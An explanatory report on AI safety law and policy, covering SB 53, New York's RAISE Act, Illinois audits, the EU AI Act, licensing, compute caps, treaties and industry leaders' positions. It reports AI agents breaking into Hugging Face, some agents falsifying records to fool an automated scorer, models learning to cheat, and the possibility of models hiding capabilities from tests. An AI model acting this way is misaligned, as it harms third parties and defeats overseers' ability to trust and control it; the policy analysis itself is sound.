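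OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without hurting anyone or causing close to $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category could apply. It might, because some agents falsified records and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But those agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether that counts as subverting the developer's controls. The reporting law may therefore not cover the best-known containment failure so far, which is a serious gap.

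The public also won't see the reports. They are exempt from public records requests, and even the versions shared with legislators may have parts removed as trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of an attack could help someone repeat it. From 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary without names.

New York's law, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is stricter in places. It uses the same thresholds but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services to run the system. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

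The bill that New York's legislators first passed, in June 2025, went much further and would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes, and the final law has no such ban. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the changes also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the hypothetical race described earlier, releasing three months before a rival was worth $4 billion, so a $3 million fine would hardly matter.

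### Protecting employees who speak up

A company can leave things out of its reports, and often only its staff will know. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the story came out.

SB 53 bans contracts that stop safety staff from reporting serious concerns to the attorney general or federal authorities, and bans retaliation against staff who report them. To be protected, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or is creating a specific and substantial danger. If she is dismissed and shows that her warning was probably a contributing factor, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel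 and brief their directors on it every quarter, leaving out any director accused in the complaint.

These protections are cheap and don't slow anyone down. Their main weakness is that they cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking and may not help her if the danger is legal. Neither law gives her much protection if she goes to a newspaper. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

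### Sending in an auditor

Another weakness of disclosure is that the company writes its own report, and audits address this. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly third-party audits of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) otherwise resembles the California and New York laws.

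Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial stake in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict note-taking and require the review to happen on its premises. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

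However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, much as companies do with their accountants. Enron had the same arrangement with Arthur Andersen, which approved its accounts for years. The auditor also checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company could pass with a weak framework and a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues wanted much deeper audits, in which auditors would have on-site access from the start of a model's development, see its internal workings, and be able to retrain it to find out what it could do without its safeguards.

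### What is already law, and who might override it

The European Union has the strongest of the four laws for frontier models, at least on paper:

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration January 2027, frameworks and audits January 2028 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| Training calculations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ |
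| Yearly revenue, for full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No minimum |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
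| Can officials stop a model? | No | No | No | They can order its withdrawal |

New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mostly covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. In Illinois, the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, so a company could ignore the requirement for a year and owe $365,000.

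Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce risks that could affect Europe as a whole, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can now investigate companies, fine them and order a model off the European market. A company with $20 billion in turnover could face a fine of $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

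Most large developers signed a voluntary code that helps them show they comply with the law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta did not sign, but both still have to obey the law. The European Union postponed another part of the act in June. The National Law Review reports that rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit decisions will now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products like medical devices, while the duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

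Europe has limited capacity to enforce its AI rules. The Commission's AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The office also faces political pressure. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, Trump accused the European Union of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

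The American federal government has mostly tried to restrain the states. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

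A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. His lawyers have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, or Congress has to override it. The states have prepared for federal legislation. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and all three states have ways to let companies comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, though Illinois would accept one only if it included independent audits. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he complained that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass anything similar, the Daily Herald reports.

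State laws can still have national effects, because a developer is unlikely to run a separate safety programme for each state. Legislators estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have also proposed legislation. After the Hugging Face attack, some members of Congress proposed that developers be able to shut down a model that poses severe risks.

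### Safety cases and licences

Under all these American laws, the company decides whether to release the model, and the state can only punish the company afterwards. Advocates of licensing object that a fine comes too late if the harm is irreversible. They want a regulator to decide whether a model can be released, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

The developer would give the regulator a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks stay within set limits, with evidence for each claim. Aviation and medical device companies already write them. A developer might argue that its model won't help a beginner make a biological weapon because the filters catch nearly every dangerous request, determined users can't get around them, and nobody can steal the weights and run the model without filters. The regulator's experts would challenge each claim, and if one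 failed, the developer would have to fix the problem or hold the model back.

This matters most when the evidence is unclear, as when Anthropic's biology tests couldn't show whether the risk was low or high. After an unclear result, the company can release the model if officials have to prove it's dangerous, but not if the company has to prove it's safe. Bengio and colleagues favour making developers prove safety, partly because developers know their own systems well and governments may not build enough expertise in time to find every danger themselves.

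Proving that something rare won't happen is very hard, though. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, a statistician can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about once in 1,000 runs. Anthropic found serious break-ins in about one of every 23,500 test runs. To show that a new model does better, a developer would need around 70,000 clean runs, and even those would be weak evidence if the model could recognise a test. For the most capable agents, a strict regulator might never accept any safety case. Cohen and colleagues would presumably accept that outcome, since they think developers shouldn't build such agents at all.

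A licensing agency also needs enough expertise to judge when to refuse a license. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the US aviation regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. AI agencies have started from a much weaker position. In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute had a $10 million annual budget, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*.

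Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public. This shows that approval before release is workable, but also that a government can use it for purposes other than safety, since much of the assessment concerns political content.

### One model under two systems

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. Under SB 53, it can start whenever it likes, provided it has published a safety framework. Halfway through, tests suggest that the model may help trained biologists plan dangerous work, but the results are ambiguous, and the company continues training. Its engineers use the finished model to write code for four months, and the company sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks.

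A safety researcher thinks the company should run another test because of the biology results. She can tell the attorney general without breaking her contract, but the attorney general can't order the test. The company's framework calls for "appropriate safeguards", so the company adds filters, judges them appropriate and releases the model. The same day, it publishes a summary of its tests with some details removed. If the filters turn out to be useless, the state can fine the company only if it broke its framework, misled the public or failed to make a required report.

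Under a full licensing system, the same company applies for approval before training. The regulator approves the run on the condition that the company protects the weights from government hackers and stops training at agreed points for tests. Auditors inside the company see the ambiguous biology results at the same time as the staff. Because the company has to show that the model is safe, it pauses training until it has strengthened its security, and its engineers can't use the model until the regulator accepts a safety case for internal use.

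The company then applies for a licence to release the model. The regulator asks for the second biology trial, which takes five months, and meanwhile allows vetted hospitals and laboratories to use the model. The trial shows that the model gives would-be attackers a small but real advantage, so the company has to improve its filters before the general release. If the trial had found no advantage, the public would have waited five months for no benefit, and some people might have gone without a useful medical tool.

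A licence required only for release would not have covered most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Anyone who worries mainly about loss of control therefore has reason to want a licence for training and internal use as well, even though it would interfere far more with a company's research.

### Limiting computing power or pace

Licensing examines models one at a time, so it might not stop the race between companies. A limit on the pace of development would apply to all of them. A government could cap the computing power that goes into any one model, or raise the cap slowly each year so that safety research could catch up. Cloud companies and chipmakers would report who was using large numbers of chips, and a regulator would compare those reports with what developers declared. In Gan's model of the race, a common limit like this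 reduced the risk more than one company's restraint did.

Caps on computing power are less effective than they look, because training methods keep improving. Suppose companies use four times as much computing power each year and methods become 2.5 times as efficient, for a combined tenfold gain every 12 months. If a regulator allowed computing power only to double each year, the same gain would take about 17 months. Even if it froze computing power, the gain would take only 30 months. A cap might also slow the improvement in methods, since researchers need chips for their experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

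Another weakness of a national cap is that it doesn't bind anyone abroad. It could also push companies to work more on methods that use less computing power, which are harder for a regulator to detect.

### Banning superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

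This prohibition is narrower than the 2023 pause letter because it leaves today's AI and more specialised systems alone. It could also last much longer, since the pause was for six months and the prohibition has no end date. The signatories don't say who would decide that scientists agree, or how much disagreement they would tolerate. Because AI researchers are so divided, a few determined sceptics could keep a ban in place for decades. Supporters can reply that people shouldn't build something while experts still disagree about whether it can be controlled.

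Deciding what a ban on superintelligence should cover is harder, because a company discovers what a new model can do by testing it, and by then the dangerous system may already exist. An enforceable ban would need a limit that applies earlier, such as a cap on computing power or a prohibition on letting AI run its own research. The signatories didn't propose such a limit, so the statement is better evidence of how widely people share the aim than of how a law would work.

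Campaigners could also ask a court to halt development. California's laws against unfair business practices let a judge order a company to stop them, but SB 53 doesn't. Complying with SB 53 wouldn't automatically protect a company from such an order, because it preserves companies' duties under other laws.

But a nonprofit that sued would have to show that it lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. The California Supreme Court made that easier in 2023 by ruling that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to fight a practice. A judge may still hesitate to halt an industry under a general consumer law when legislators have chosen a much milder rule for the same companies. If the nonprofit won, the judge would also have to define which models are too advanced, without a regulator's expert staff.

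### Rules that cross borders

More than 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, proposed a more modest step in an open letter on 13 October 2026. They called for an international body to set common standards for containing AI systems and record containment failures, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Riehl, 2026). Companies would report every security incident involving such a failure, and the reports would eventually become public.

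This would fill the gap in SB 53, because an escape would count even if nobody got hurt. Aviation became safer partly because investigators study near misses as well as crashes and share what they learn. But the body would have no obvious way to punish a company that kept quiet. A company may also be slow to recognize an incident, since OpenAI's agents used a message board for weeks before the company understood what was happening. Riehl reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a stronger "technology stability board" that would also regulate testing and release.

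Some campaigners want a treaty that limits AI development itself. Maxime Fournes, leader of the campaign group PauseAI, told SBS News (*'We're not ready'*) that his group is trying to persuade Canada, Australia and European countries to form a coalition. Such a coalition could set an example, but it would leave out the United States and China, where most frontier models come from. The American official Michael Kratsios said at the United Nations in September 2025 that his government would "totally reject" centralised control of AI by international bodies (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). This position would still leave room for a direct agreement between the United States and China.

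The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty starts from such an agreement. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of California's threshold and well below what GPT-4 is thought to have needed. Countries would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and open it to monitoring. With a higher registration limit, small clusters could carry out banned training runs unnoticed, whereas 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations.

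Members could count new advanced AI chips as they leave the factory, because nearly all of them come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A data centre with 30,000 of these chips would be hard to hide because it uses roughly as much electricity as a small city. Inspectors could also check what declared chips are doing. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would hand over a record of its training, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of it to see whether they got the same snapshots.

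Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer used 10% of its chips for a secret project, inspectors who examined 50 at random would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one of them. If it used only 1%, their chance would fall to about 40%, and they would have to examine about 300 chips to be 95% sure of catching it. Sampling can't find chips that a country never declared, so a treaty would also have to account for the millions of chips already in use, including any smuggled ones.

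Research is much harder to inspect than hardware. A better training method might fit in a few pages of code, and a small team could develop it on legal equipment. The draft treaty therefore also bans some AI research. Enforcing that ban would require governments to watch what scientists work on, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips. If methods kept improving anyway, members would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power until it started to apply to ordinary computers.

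## How do the concerns of industry leaders differ?

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now describe much the same dangers as safety advocates. They disagree with the advocates about how far to slow down, who should decide, and whether companies may keep building systems that nobody can yet show to be safe. The heads of Meta and Nvidia see less danger and want each company to set its own pace.

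### Nine hours in September

On the morning of 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay asking companies to "pace the frontier", which means slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how other industry leaders responded over the next nine hours. Musk endorsed the essay within about an hour and Altman by lunchtime. That evening, Hassabis called it the right direction, though he thought the details needed work. Altman had also told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

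Zuckerberg and Huang refused to join, arguing that customers and courts already punish unsafe products. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, welcomed slower development and embedded evaluators but objected to leaving the matter to "a handful of entities", Huamani reports. He wanted universities and other countries involved. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, thinks people increase the danger when they treat models as if they were human, and he named Anthropic's Claude as an example.

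David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, replied most sharply, telling Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves if they were so worried. He wrote that they could avoid superintelligence simply by agreeing among themselves not to create it (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). If they didn't, he would conclude that they wanted rules that favoured them, or votes. He also told CBS that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

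Sacks objected in particular to Amodei's request for an exemption from antitrust law. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, because doing so raises prices, and a judge could see an agreement to build weaker models as similar. Amodei wanted companies to be able to discuss a slowdown without that risk. Sacks said it felt as if they were bargaining over a basic duty, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg interview.

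Sacks is right that nothing stops a company from slowing down alone. But in Gan's model of the race, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule would. Companies may not be free to agree on such a rule without an exemption or a law. Sacks also conceded to Bloomberg that transparency and audit standards would be a good idea if the auditors were truly independent.

### How Altman's position changed

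Altman had once asked for much stricter rules. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. That month he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They suggested an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, and thought companies might agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year.

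Industry leaders disagreed when legislators started to write rules. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California bill that the governor later vetoed, saying Congress should deal with the risks of advanced AI instead. Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state laws. Two months later, Altman told senators it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing powerful AI.

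By Altman's second appearance, the government was hostile to regulation, the Chinese company DeepSeek had nearly matched American models, and OpenAI had a much larger business to protect. An unflattering explanation is that he asked for licences when no licensing bill was near and objected once a strict bill might pass. His views could also have changed for honest reasons, but advocates learned not to rely on a chief executive's support before there was a specific bill.

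Amodei moved more steadily toward supporting regulation. In June 2025 he publicly opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and asked for a national disclosure rule instead. Musk's position is less clear. He signed the 2023 pause letter but founded a competitor to OpenAI within months, and by 2025 that company had one of the weaker safety records in the industry.

OpenAI resumed asking for binding rules in September 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack was a good reason to change position, but by then members of Congress were also pressing for action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that endorsing safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

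### What Anthropic wants Congress to do

In June 2026 Amodei asked for rules modelled on those for aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that Anthropic had earlier supported only disclosure because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have produced paperwork while missing the real problem. He thought Mythos Preview's hacking ability had settled the question. He now wanted outside experts to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research, and he wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed.

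The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay. The framework would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a well-funded developer with nothing to sell yet, which California's full requirements do not. Anthropic also proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies so that a developer couldn't choose a lenient one, a protection that Illinois lacks. These ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

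None of this limited the speed of development. In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps to address that: evaluators embedded in every frontier company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't act as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, so he thought studying them to learn how to control stronger ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but governments could have used the extra time too. In his June essay, he complains that legislation takes years while AI keeps advancing.

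On 30 November he set out five principles for a federal law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine every frontier model. The government can block its release, and can also block training or internal use.
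3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
5. A further rule moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The power to block training and internal use is the biggest change since June. It would have applied to the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and doesn't want compliance with the new law to protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who favours much stronger limits, agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But he considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he sees little benefit in a race to match them.

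Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which makes a federal law more likely. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Trump would veto any such law, and said he doubted that enough Republicans would vote to override the veto.

### How would anyone know that a company had slowed down?

Anthropic has started to follow some of these principles voluntarily. Stanton reports that the company now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on making future models more capable. It also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment.

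The two-month delay is the larger step. If Anthropic trained a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by at most 12%, and probably less, because people and older models would keep working in the meantime. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

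That finding is compatible with what the leaders promised, even though it looks damning. According to Huamani, Altman wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". A company could double its speed and still truthfully say that it was going slower than it could have. Outsiders can't observe how fast it would have gone without its promise, so a promise of this kind needs a measurable limit.

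In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's principles, Altman and Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would agree on a limit and raise it over time, but only after showing that their safeguards were adequate for the next step (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This resembles the annual limit the two men suggested in 2023.

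A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki had proposed perplexity as the shared measure, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. A tester feeds the model a passage one word at a time and records the probability, *p*, that the model gave to each word that actually came next. For a passage of *n* words:

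perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose the model gives the four words of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This means the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would mean a minimum perplexity.

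The measure takes little computation, and it falls fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power, so a company could usually tell in advance whether a training run would cross the limit.

A limit based on perplexity would be incomplete, though, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the limit could put all its spare computing power into reinforcement learning, which is also how OpenAI's models learned to cheat before the Hugging Face attack. A badly chosen limit could therefore make agents more dangerous. Regulators could add a second limit based on the tasks a model can complete, but a model that recognised the test might hide what it could do.

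### OpenAI's federal rules and Hassabis's standards body

OpenAI wants both a national law and an agreement between companies. Chris Lehane, who runs its public policy work, set out the company's preferred federal framework shortly before Amodei's September essay. Huamani lists common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear rules for reporting incidents, and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would support international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop, even if this held back its own models. The parts Huamani quotes don't include a government power to block a model, which is central to Amodei's plan.

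Hassabis proposed a standards body that would write tests for frontier models and run them in areas that matter to national security. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. He thinks the industry would probably have to fund the body because it would need very expensive staff and a lot of computing power.

Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join the financial body, which can fine or expel them. A federal agency oversees it. An AI body set up the same way would be a real regulator, whoever paid for it. If companies could leave whenever they liked, it would have little more force than the White House Accord. Industry money could also make the body reluctant to rule against its largest contributor, although a compulsory fee set by law would reduce that danger.

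### Where the leaders and the advocates disagree

The table compares the two groups of leaders with advocates who share Bengio's views. It simplifies, since people within each group disagree as well.

| | Advocates | Leaders who favour pacing | Leaders who oppose a joint slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fears | Loss of control, catastrophic misuse, concentrated power | The same, plus an authoritarian state taking the lead | Unreliable products that lose customers' trust |
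| Who decides | Regulators and independent experts | Amodei: government. OpenAI: companies by agreement, plus national law | Each company |
| Voluntary or binding | Binding | Binding, with voluntary steps until then | Voluntary, with lawsuits as a backstop |
| Who must prove what | Developers prove safety before training and before release | Amodei: officials find an unacceptable risk. OpenAI: developers show adequate safeguards before passing a limit | Victims prove harm in court |
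| Slow or stop | Slow down now; many would prohibit superintelligence for the time being | Slow down but keep building | Slow down only to fix a known fault |
| China | Faces the same danger, so has a reason to agree | Limits how far democracies can slow down | Huang has argued against strict limits on chip sales |
| Cost of delay | Small beside a catastrophe | Real, but worth paying for a limited slowdown | Too high without a specific fault |

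Industry leaders' lists of concerns are surprisingly similar. Bengio could easily include the four dangers from Amodei's June essay in a speech. Huang and Amodei also differ on China in ways that suit their businesses, since US chip restrictions reduce Nvidia's sales but remove a potential competitor to Anthropic. These business interests don't make either man's position wrong.

The disagreement over the burden of proof matters more in practice. Under Amodei's principles, a model with ambiguous test results could probably go ahead, because officials would have to find an unacceptable risk to block it. Bengio wants the developer to convince independent experts before training begins, so the same results would hold the model back.

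Bengio and Amodei also disagree about how much risk is tolerable. Bengio writes that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Amodei replies to people with this outlook that risk can never be exactly zero but that careful choices can make it very small. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with fixed odds. If Bengio means zero literally, no regulator could apply his standard, because even aviation accepts a tiny risk of a crash. But aviation regulators set a numerical limit and make the manufacturer show that the aircraft meets it, while Amodei hasn't said how small he means by "very small".

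The leaders who favour pacing also give more weight to what people would lose from a delay. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Stopping AI would keep those cures from people who are ill now. He still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

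### How much time does a lead over China buy?

Amodei limits his own proposal in his September essay, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them.

If American companies slow down while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the Americans can gain only as much time for safety work as the lead they started with. Suppose they are six months ahead and cut their speed by half. The lead disappears after 12 months, in which they make six months' worth of progress, so they gain six months for safety work. If they cut their speed by only a quarter, the lead lasts two years, but they still gain six months.

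Britain's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. If the overall lead is similar, the slowdown Amodei thinks safe would gain about half a year, less than the "extra year or two" he hopes for. To gain a year or two, the United States would have to hold China back, reach an agreement with it, or accept being overtaken.

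Amodei wants to hold China back by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, closing off its remote access to data centres, protecting model weights, and stopping distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. The arithmetic is also slightly too pessimistic, because a rival that learns by copying will slow down when the leader does. Still, these restrictions make an agreement harder to reach, since Amodei is asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to keep it behind.

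Advocates of regulation dispute the premise. Bengio argues that neither country and none of the companies is ready to build such systems safely. If he is right, it matters little who builds them first, because whoever does will lose control of them. It matters a great deal if developers can solve alignment, so the argument about China depends mostly on how likely people think a careful developer is to succeed.

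### Similar warnings at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). France convened the meeting, and Bengio, Altman and Amodei spoke, along with Clément Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, had been the target of OpenAI's agents.

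The chief executives' warnings may have been hard to tell apart from the critic's. Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI," and Amodei said that AI could endanger humanity as a whole if people managed it badly. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that both asked governments for safeguards and for a world in which no single company or country holds all the power of AI. Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing.

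*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* went further, asking for compulsory liability insurance, proof of safety before both training and release, and licences like those for medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Bengio also rejected the companies' explanation for their speed, saying "The race is not a law of nature." The companies had said they would slow down if they could, and he said that they could, but he told governments not to count on them to do it.

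Bengio's argument and the theory of the race are compatible. A company in a prisoner's dilemma can hold back, but doing so puts it at a disadvantage, which is the usual reason for a common rule. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, and answered that independent experts had confirmed how the agents behaved. That confirmation is a better reason to take the warnings seriously than the companies' sincerity.

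The governments disagreed about how to respond. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the companies were telling the world that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global institutions. China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The United States can veto any Security Council resolution, so it can block binding rules from that body. Within days, however, the White House had agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, so it apparently objects less to an agreement with one rival than to global rules.

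### Bengio's appeal to company staff

Two weeks later, in an open letter that Transformer published on 8 October, Bengio (2026) asked employees of frontier companies to consider whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be "pushing humanity towards the brink". He wrote that they should leave if they truly put safety first.

He admits that for years he dismissed his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He also grants that employees have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to release. He doesn't expect governments to act in time either.

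Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic a few weeks earlier. Coxon told *Time* that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on making their own part of the work safe, even if they thought there was a decent chance of the whole thing getting out of control.

The companies answer that if careful people abstain, less careful people will build the same systems. Amodei founded Anthropic on the belief that its presence would lower the total risk, and he writes that staying out would deprive people of AI's benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian powers. Bengio observes that each American company thinks it must reach advanced AI first because only it would use the technology morally. But at most one company can be the most careful, so the others are making the race worse by their own reasoning.

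Amodei's idea of a race to the top also partly supports Bengio's position. Amodei says that other companies change their practices when recruits turn them down and say why. If losing a few recruits can do that, losing experienced staff who explain why they are leaving should have at least as much effect.

OpenAI's history suggests a less hopeful outcome, in which a company's most worried employees leave, and with them perhaps the people most likely to notice a problem. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team working on how to control future superintelligence, left in May 2024, and Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike moved to Anthropic, so the field kept his skills, but OpenAI went on to build more powerful models without either of them.

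Some employees have instead tried to change the rules by signing letters, which means giving up much less than resigning would. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to let staff raise safety concerns in public without retaliation. The following year, California passed a law protecting some of these warnings. More than 1,200 employees signed the July 2026 letter about tools for slowing AI development, two months before their chief executives endorsed pacing. Nobody has shown that these letters caused the changes that followed.

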